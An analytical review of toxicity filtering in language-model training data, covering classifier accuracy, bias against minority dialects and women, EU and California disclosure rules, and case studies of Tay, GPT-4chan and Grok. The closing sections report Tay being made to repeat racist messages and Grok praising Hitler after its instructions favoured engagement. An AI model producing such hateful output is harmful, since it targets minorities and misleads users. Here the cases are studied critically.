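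Quality filters are no substitute for toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one quality filter to recognise text like Wikipedia's and another to recognise text like the pages that Reddit users link to. The first removed 15% of all sentences but kept about 90% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged, and the second removed 45% but kept 69%. Deleting the same shares of sentences at random would have left 85% and 55% of the flagged ones, so by this measure both filters were worse than chance at removing toxic text.

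### What a better judge costs

Using a large language model as the filter would add substantially to the computation needed for training. By a common rule of thumb, running a neural network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. Training a model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes about 48 billion operations per token. Filtering the text with another model of that size would take about 16 billion, a third as much. A classifier with 149 million parameters would take about 0.3 billion, less than 1% of the training computation.

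The usual compromise is distillation, in which a large model labels a sample and a small classifier learns to imitate its labels. Arnett and colleagues trained Celadon this way on labels from Llama 3.1. At the speeds they measured, labelling three billion texts on a single Nvidia H100 chip would take almost 12 years with Llama and about 100 days with Celadon.

Celadon predicts the five scores, each from 0 to 3, that Llama gave to texts in the audit of Common Corpus. Arnett and colleagues trained it on about 640,000 of those texts and tested it on another 133,000.

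| Category | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 79.9% | 74.5% |

Ordinary accuracy figures overstate how well Celadon works because most texts score 0. For disability, 97.9% of the training texts scored 0, so a program that always answered 0 would be right about 98% of the time. Celadon's weighted accuracy, which is meant to correct for this imbalance, is roughly 70 to 75%. When Celadon misjudges a biased or violent text, it most often scores the text one step too low, so these errors tend to leave toxic text in the corpus.

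Even the weighted figures show only how well Celadon imitates Llama, whose labels people had checked on only a handful of texts.

### TTP and HarmFormer

Mendu and colleagues compared their labels with human judgements on the 491 expert-labelled pages from their corpus audit. In that audit, GPT-4o followed a set of instructions they call TTP. They distilled GPT-4o's judgements into HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters, using about 253,000 pages for training and about 14,000 for testing.

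In the table, precision is the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages that the method flags. The scores for TTP use the experts' labels as the standard, while those for HarmFormer use TTP's labels.

| Type of harm | TTP: precision | TTP: recall | HarmFormer: precision | HarmFormer: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 73% | 61% | 59% | 44% |
| Ideological harm | 80% | 57% | 64% | 57% |
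| Sexual content | 89% | 87% | 92% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 59% | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| Any of the five | 87% | 79% | 88% | 81% |

Both methods are good at finding pornography and much worse at finding hatred, the category closest to toxic language. HarmFormer finds 44% of the hateful and violent pages that TTP would flag, and TTP finds 61% of those that experts would flag. If HarmFormer caught nothing that TTP had missed, it would find about 27% of the pages that experts consider toxic in this category. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, and TTP's 61% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points because it is based on 43 pages.

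Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. TTP has trouble with the same pages, so HarmFormer's training labels already contained the mistake.

A public OpenAI test set of 1,680 short texts allows a fairer comparison because its labels don't come from TTP. HarmFormer found 84% of the toxic texts with a precision of 64%, while Perspective found 55% with a precision of 82%. TTP found 91% with a precision of 72%. Switching from Perspective to HarmFormer would therefore catch more toxic text but also remove more harmless text.

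HarmFormer can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Doubling the limit from 512 raised precision and recall by about two percentage points each, which suggests that some of the evidence for classifying a page appears after the first 512 tokens. HarmFormer could still miss an insult near the end of a long discussion thread unless the developer split the page into parts.

### Removing tokens instead of pages

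The filters described so far usually discard a whole page for the sake of a few words. Rathi and Radford tested a finer method, in which a classifier scores every token using the words on both sides of it. Training then uses this loss:

loss = −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to token i, and mᵢ is 0 for filtered tokens and 1 for all others. Loss masking, the milder version, keeps the filtered tokens as context but never trains the model to predict them. Removal, the stricter version, also replaces them with a placeholder. If a 600-token match report ends with a 15-token insult, a document filter has to drop all 600 tokens or keep the insult, whereas a token filter could drop only the 15.

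Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models with 521 million parameters on text after filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same damage to medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less harm to biology than filtering documents. In their largest models, token removal caused a 7,000-fold loss of training efficiency on medicine, while document filtering caused only about a 30-fold loss.

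The method needs labels for individual tokens, and few such labels exist. Rathi and Radford produced them from features inside one of Google's Gemma models and trained a small classifier on them. Training the classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well, which would make the method easier to apply elsewhere. When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. In larger models, lowering the threshold to remove more text could compensate for the errors, but the models then did worse on everything else too.

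These experiments concern knowledge, and toxicity may well behave differently. After training to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suspect that to do this, the filtered model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That would not work for toxicity, because a model trained without toxic passages would still have seen the same words in harmless passages.

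### Why most of what a filter removes can be harmless

A filter that classifies most pages correctly can still remove more non-toxic pages than toxic ones. For example, if 4% of pages are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 57% of the pages it removes are non-toxic.

| Of 1,000 pages | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 36 | 4 | 40 |
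| Harmless | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| All | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Of the 84 pages removed, 48 are harmless, or 57%. In general, if p is the share of toxic pages, r is the share of them that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless pages that it wrongly flags, the harmless share of what it removes is

f(1 − p) / [rp + f(1 − p)]

The rarer the target is, the larger the share of removed pages that are harmless. Pages that promote hatred or violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl in Mendu and colleagues' audit. If a filter for those pages had the same error rates, about 97% of the pages it removed would be harmless. When 4% of pages are toxic, a filter would have to flag fewer than about 0.4% of harmless pages to keep the harmless share of its removals below 10%.

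TTP's precision of 87% could be lower on the web if toxic pages are rarer there than in its test set, where they made up as much as a third of the pages. It could also be higher, because many of the non-toxic test pages discussed harmful subjects, while a random sample would have far more shopping pages and recipes, which a reasonable filter would not flag.

Filters often seem to remove text they should keep. In the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence describing how doctors examine warts. Annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in the audit, but this figure is only a rough guide. The annotators were two linguistics students, who agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, and the researchers had chosen many cases because automated systems disagreed on them.

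In the invented example, the filter removes only 5% of the harmless pages. Most developers could accept losing those 48 pages if they were a random selection, but some groups' text is much more likely to be among them.

### Minority dialects and C4's word list

In the best-known study, Dodge and colleagues sorted C4's documents by dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places they were sent from. They then compared the versions of the corpus made with and without the word-list filter.

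| Most likely dialect of the document | Removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African-American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The gap is too large to dismiss, although the dialect labels are rough. A model trained on tweets might label a web page as African-American English partly because it contains slang or swearing, which also makes the page more likely to match the word list. The list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed.

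The dialect was already rare in C4 before the developers applied the word list. The removal rate implies that the list reduced its share from only about 0.11% to 0.07%, so the list was not the main reason for the scarcity. The rest must come from the dialect model, earlier filters, or what Common Crawl had collected.

Dodge and colleagues also grouped 100,000 removed documents by subject. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mention sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mention race or ethnicity. In a small sample read by hand, 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sample was the kind of text the list was meant to catch, but the rest included text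 from which a model might learn about gay people's ordinary lives. The researchers recommend against using word lists to filter web corpora at all.

### Models that lose the dialect

Removing a group's text matters most if it makes the model worse for that group. Welbl and colleagues found unequal losses across groups after pretraining on filtered text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they detoxified a model that was already trained. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium. One trained it further on non-toxic comments, two steered its word choices during generation, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

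The researchers measured the damage as perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so a higher value means worse prediction. One of the steering methods raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. Before any treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English. Another method, which could be applied at different strengths, raised that ratio to almost 400 at the highest strength. No developer would want a setting that extreme, but the gap widened with strength for every method whose strength the researchers could vary.

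Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared the treated models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of ordinary GPT-2. When the tweets were in African-American English, all the treated models were more likely to go off topic. The methods did make the models' text less toxic, but they also made the models worse for some users.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. All four methods relied on comments that crowdworkers had labeled toxic or harmless. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on the same labels would make the same error, but the experiment did not filter any pretraining data.

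### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier provide more recent figures, which cover text about people rather than text by them. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 release, found the names of people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions on average. Their term "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

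| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
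| Quality filter (Reddit links) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Every toxicity filter removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men of the same origin, except for one tie. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate for Western men. Perspective's removal rates barely differed between the groups, but at a threshold of 0.8 it removed almost nothing.

The five toxicity filters have a small effect on women's share of mentions in the corpus as a whole. C4's word list has the largest effect, lowering the share from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filter based on Reddit links changes it more, raising it to 24.7%. A developer concerned about how often women appear in a corpus should therefore examine the quality filter too.

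The toxicity filters remove mentions of women in some occupations more than others. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most frequent occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most frequent before filtering. Among post-colonial women, models were more prominent in the removed mentions than before filtering. For men, the removed mentions had roughly the same mix of occupations as the rest. Part of the gap between women and men therefore comes from removing pornography, which many developers would do anyway. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it doesn't show how the filters affect text about anyone else.

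### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to transgender people and world regions. They tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use. The table shows how often some of these systems flagged sentences that mention each group.

| Group mentioned | C4's word list | HateBase list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard |
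|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 37.9% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 98.7% |

According to the paper, these percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They therefore do not measure the share of each group's mentions that a filter would remove from the web. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another, and the word list is responsible for eight of the 10 and 50 of the 100. The word list's rate among flagged sentences would be 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, but it would remove 0.8% of all the sentences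 about the first group and 5% of those about the second.

The figures don't quite fit the paper's description either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group. For sentences about cisgender people, they add up to only 77%. The sample must differ from the description, so the exact gaps may be unreliable.

The audit shows that the systems respond to different things. C4's word list and the guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people much more often than those about cisgender people, while the HateBase list and Dolma's classifier flagged them slightly less often. The guardrails also agreed with C4's word list more than with the other filters. Sexual vocabulary is a likely cause of both patterns. It might also explain the very high rates for Central Americans, if many of those sentences came from adult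 sites, but the paper doesn't test this.

The filters also missed some harmful text. The researchers ran the guardrails on about 257,000 sentences that no filter had flagged. One guardrail, MD-Judge, classed 2,948 of them, or about 1%, as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people.

### Ways to lose less

Better labels would address the cause that Xu and colleagues identified. Developers could recruit annotators who know the dialects in question, but this costs more, and Xu and colleagues found existing methods for correcting biased labels far from perfect. Hartvigsen and colleagues showed that better examples help a classifier detect hatred expressed in polite words. None of the studies discussed here tested whether a model pretrained on a corpus filtered with corrected labels handles minority dialects better.

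Filters that considered context would be less likely to remove news reports and medical pages, which is why Mendu and colleagues label topical pages separately. They have tested the labels against experts but have not trained a language model on the resulting corpus, and their tools are weak on hate and violence.

Arnett and colleagues propose adding up Celadon's five scores and treating each text according to its total. Texts with low totals stay unchanged, those with middling totals get a written warning, and a large model rewrites those with totals of 7 or more. The scheme would lose little historical text, but it can be too lenient. A text that calls for violence against an ethnic group could score 3 for race, 3 for violence and 0 for everything else. Its total of 6 would count as mild toxicity, so it would stay in the corpus with a warning. Arnett and colleagues did not train a model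 on the treated corpus, so its effect on output is unknown.

Rewriting has been tested more. Maini and colleagues trained models on rewritten web pages, and Jiang and colleagues showed that much of the factual content can survive rewriting. Neither group measured the effect on minority dialects. A model asked to remove hostility from a comment in African-American English might also turn it into standard English, and counting the surviving documents would not reveal that loss.

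A developer could also leave the corpus alone and reduce toxicity after pretraining. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on more toxic text could end up less toxic after this treatment. This approach avoids removing anyone's text, but Xu and colleagues' results show that biased labels can do similar damage at the later stage. Xu and colleagues used old methods and an old model, and the newer experiments with steering and preference training did not report results by dialect.

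Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers who release a word list also publish how often it flags text about different groups. This requires no retraining. A developer could do the same for a classifier by running it on a sample of harmless text from each group before filtering the corpus.

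## What developers disclose and what public failures show

To judge how a developer has handled toxic training text, an outsider needs to know which filter and threshold the developer used, how much text the filter removed, and how the model's output changed. Some developers used to publish much of this, but the companies with the strongest models now publish almost none of it.

### From exact rules to general assurances

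Google built C4 to train T5 and described the dataset's word-list filter exactly in the 2019 T5 paper. Dodge and colleagues could therefore work out whose text the filter removed.

DeepMind cited that finding in its 2021 paper on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The team used SafeSearch, the filter that hides explicit pages in Google's search results, because word lists remove too much harmless text about minority groups. SafeSearch is proprietary, so outsiders could not audit it the way Dodge and colleagues audited the word list. It also targets explicit material rather than insults.

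Meta argued for filtering less. Its 2023 Llama 2 paper reports that a classifier rated about 0.2% of the pretraining documents as toxic, and that Meta left them in. Meta gave three reasons: the model would be more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, heavy filtering can erase some demographic groups from the data, and a model that has seen such text needs fewer examples in safety training. Experiments by other researchers, mostly on much smaller models, give each reason some support.

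Later papers tend to be vaguer about filtering. In their survey of technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, whose developers mention no filtering of harmful text.

Developers of fully open models still give details about their filtering. *Dolma*, which describes the corpus for the first OLMo models, reports training a hate classifier on Jigsaw's public comments, compares two thresholds and announces stricter filtering for future versions. Because the classifier learned from Jigsaw's labels, it probably shares some of Perspective's blind spots.

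*Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models from Switzerland. Its developers filtered web text with toxicity classifiers for nine languages, including Chinese, Polish and Portuguese, and published the distribution of scores in each. They exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages because they considered these sources already filtered by the way they were selected. That is reasonable for code, but the educational pages were selected with a classifier for teaching value, which might well accept a clear essay that expresses contempt for some group.

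### What companies publish about their newest models

The summaries that EU law requires are now often the most detailed public statements about the training data of leading models. They include OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) from SpacexAI, formerly xAI. For Google, the table uses the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which describes a model from November 2025.

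| Model | Statement about filtering in general | Statement about illegal or harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Text "filtered for quality and safety" | Measures "may include" automated filters, keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | "Curated and filtered for quality and safety" | Filtering, keyword rules and classifiers |
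| Gemini 3 Pro | Safety filtering and quality filtering | Filtering "on a case-by-case basis", including of pornographic and violent content |

None of these statements mentions insults or hate speech, names a classifier, or gives a threshold, the amount of text removed or a measured effect. "Filtered for safety" could mean that a filter removed 0.1% of the text or 30%. Experiments by Longpre and colleagues suggest that this difference would matter a great deal.

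The summaries are more informative about sources. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpacexAI all report training on some users' conversations, subject to privacy settings and other conditions, and SpacexAI also used posts from the social network X. Maynard compares such filings in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and finds that Meta's Muse Spark has the same broad mix of public, licensed, private, crawled, user and machine-written data as the OpenAI and xAI models. Chats and social media posts are likely to contain abuse, but a company's use of them does not show how much abuse remained after filtering.

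Machine-written data can also pass on traits that no filter detects, so it matters which model wrote it. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources, as well as specialised models that it does not name. Anthropic lists only types of model and adds that some of the data came from models it has not released.

A developer could report, for example, that a filter removed 4% of documents and reduced toxic output by a third without revealing which websites or books the model was trained on. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping the makeup of their training data secret, but that is a weak reason for withholding those two numbers.

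### What European law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for this summary, which covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must list the types of content, their sizes in broad ranges and the main sources, but not the exact mix.

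The only mandatory question about removing harmful text concerns content that is illegal under EU law. The European Commission singles out child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. Providers need only describe their measures in general terms, without details of internal practices. The question does not cover data selection for other purposes, such as making a model more capable.

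Most toxic text is legal. EU countries must criminalise public incitement to racial hatred, so a filter for that would arguably belong in the answer, but a filter for ordinary insults would not. A provider could therefore complete the form correctly without mentioning toxicity.

Providers that crawl the web themselves must list the domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10% of all domains (smaller companies can list fewer). Such a list would show whether a developer had collected much text from a particular hate forum. But AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named specific websites by August. OpenAI lists categories such as "community and general-interest sites", which could include both gardening forums and 4chan.

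The obligation to publish a summary of training content took effect on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four published summaries in January 2026, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* counted 80 summaries and listed 46 models that still seemed to need one.

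The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Apertus received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark each received a C and a D+. The grades measure how fully and clearly a provider completed the form, not how well it filtered its data, and providers with few sources can earn a high grade more easily. Bria, an image model trained only on licensed pictures, also scored well, partly because the form requires little information about licensed data.

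### What California requires

California's training-data law, AB 2013, comes closer to requiring disclosure of toxicity filtering. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available in the state have had to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must describe modifications to the datasets, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Under the statute, developers must state whether they cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. Removing toxic pages is a form of cleaning, so developers that do it should disclose it. But the statute does not require them to disclose the filtering threshold, how much they removed or how the removal affected the model.

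The law is also hard to enforce. In *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, the lawyer Parker points out that the law leaves "high-level" undefined and provides no compliance mechanism. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were general.

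xAI sued to block the law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, summarises its two main arguments, that the law takes trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. If courts accepted the second argument, it could also threaten any future law that required developers to publish toxicity measurements.

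### Tay

Because developers disclose so little, people often look to public failures for evidence about training data. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft blamed Tay's offensive posts on a coordinated attack by users who exploited a vulnerability. Tay would repeat a message when a user told it to, and some of its worst posts were repetitions. Microsoft never published enough detail to explain the others. Tay may have learned from users' messages, or it may have imitated the conversation it was in without any lasting change.

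Tay is poor evidence that a model trained on toxic text becomes toxic, though people often cite it as proof. Microsoft described Tay's original data as public text that its team had cleaned and filtered, and the trouble began only after release. The case does show that filtering the original data offers little protection if strangers can later get a chatbot to say what they choose. Tay also predates today's large language models, so even a full account of its failure might not apply to them.

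### GPT-4chan

The cause of the toxic output is much clearer for GPT-4chan, which the machine-learning researcher and video maker Yannic Kilcher released in June 2022. Kilcher took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on more than three years of posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. The resulting model imitated the board's posts, including their slurs. Kilcher then had bots use it to post about 15,000 messages on the board in a day. Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, later blocked downloads.

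Outsiders knew the starting model and the source of the fine-tuning data, so they could compare the model before and after fine-tuning. The 4chan posts almost certainly made GPT-J more toxic. But Kilcher did not train a second copy on the same number of posts from a civil forum, so no one can tell from the project how much of the effect came from hostile content and how much from informal forum posts in general. The bots also replied in threads that were already hostile, and such prompts make the output of nearly any base model more toxic.

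GPT-4chan is an extreme case because all its fine-tuning data came from one notorious board. A developer deciding whether to remove a small share of toxic pages from a mixed corpus can learn little from it. The controlled experiment by Li and colleagues, which varied the share of 4chan text in pretraining, is much more relevant to that decision.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". The instructions, the posts Grok was reading and the training data may each have contributed.

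The evidence is strongest for the instructions as a cause. xAI reported that it ran experiments to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces its account. xAI blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values.

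This is better evidence than companies usually provide after a failure, because changing the instructions while keeping the model the same tests whether the instructions caused the behavior. But xAI gives no figures, such as how many replies it tested or how often Grok became hateful with and without each line. Another instruction, not among the three, may also have contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had updated Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

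Grok's output also depended on the posts it was reading. xAI said the update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Following the instruction to match a post's tone would do little harm in a friendly thread but would produce more hateful text in a hateful one.

Nobody outside the company knows how much the training data contributed to Grok's praise of Hitler. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed, along with the material it gathers from X. SpacexAI confirms that X posts were in the pretraining data of Grok 4.5, but that is a later model. A few days after the incident, Elon Musk, who owned xAI, complained that the internet has far more left-wing text than right-wing, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That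 Praised Hitler*. His claim about political balance does not explain why Grok praised Hitler.

European disclosure law would have helped little. The European Commission does not require providers to disclose material that a model retrieves only while running, and its disclosure form has no question about a chatbot's instructions. Providers of models placed on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary of the training data, so xAI does not yet have to describe the data behind the model that failed.

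### Why a failure rarely identifies the data

xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the model can be true of what triggered the failure even if the training data made it possible. Suppose that researchers could test old and new instructions on two versions of a chatbot, one trained on ordinary web text and one on filtered text. These invented figures show the share of hateful replies in hostile threads:

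| Instructions | Model trained on ordinary text | Model trained on filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| New | 10% | 2% |

The new instructions make hateful replies 100 times as common in the ordinary model, so it is fair to blame them. But training on filtered text would have prevented four out of five of those replies. A company investigating a failure can easily test the effect of the instructions by changing them. To test the effect of filtering, it would have to pretrain another model, which hardly any company would do to explain an incident it has already fixed.

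The share of a chatbot's replies that are hateful is usually unknown. If a chatbot writes 10 million replies in a day and one in a million is hateful, users will have ten shocking screenshots. They would also have ten if it wrote 1,000 replies and 1% were hateful. Screenshots show that a system can produce such text but not how often it does, and without that rate nobody can tell whether different training data would have lowered it.

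A developer could make such cases more informative by keeping the exact instructions, the retrieved posts, the random settings and a copy of the model. Investigators could then replay the same threads many times, changing one thing at a time. They could also run the threads through models whose training data is public, such as Apertus. The comparison would be rough, because the models would differ in more than their data, but it could show whether the same instructions and posts also lead to hateful output from a model whose training data went through a documented toxicity filter.
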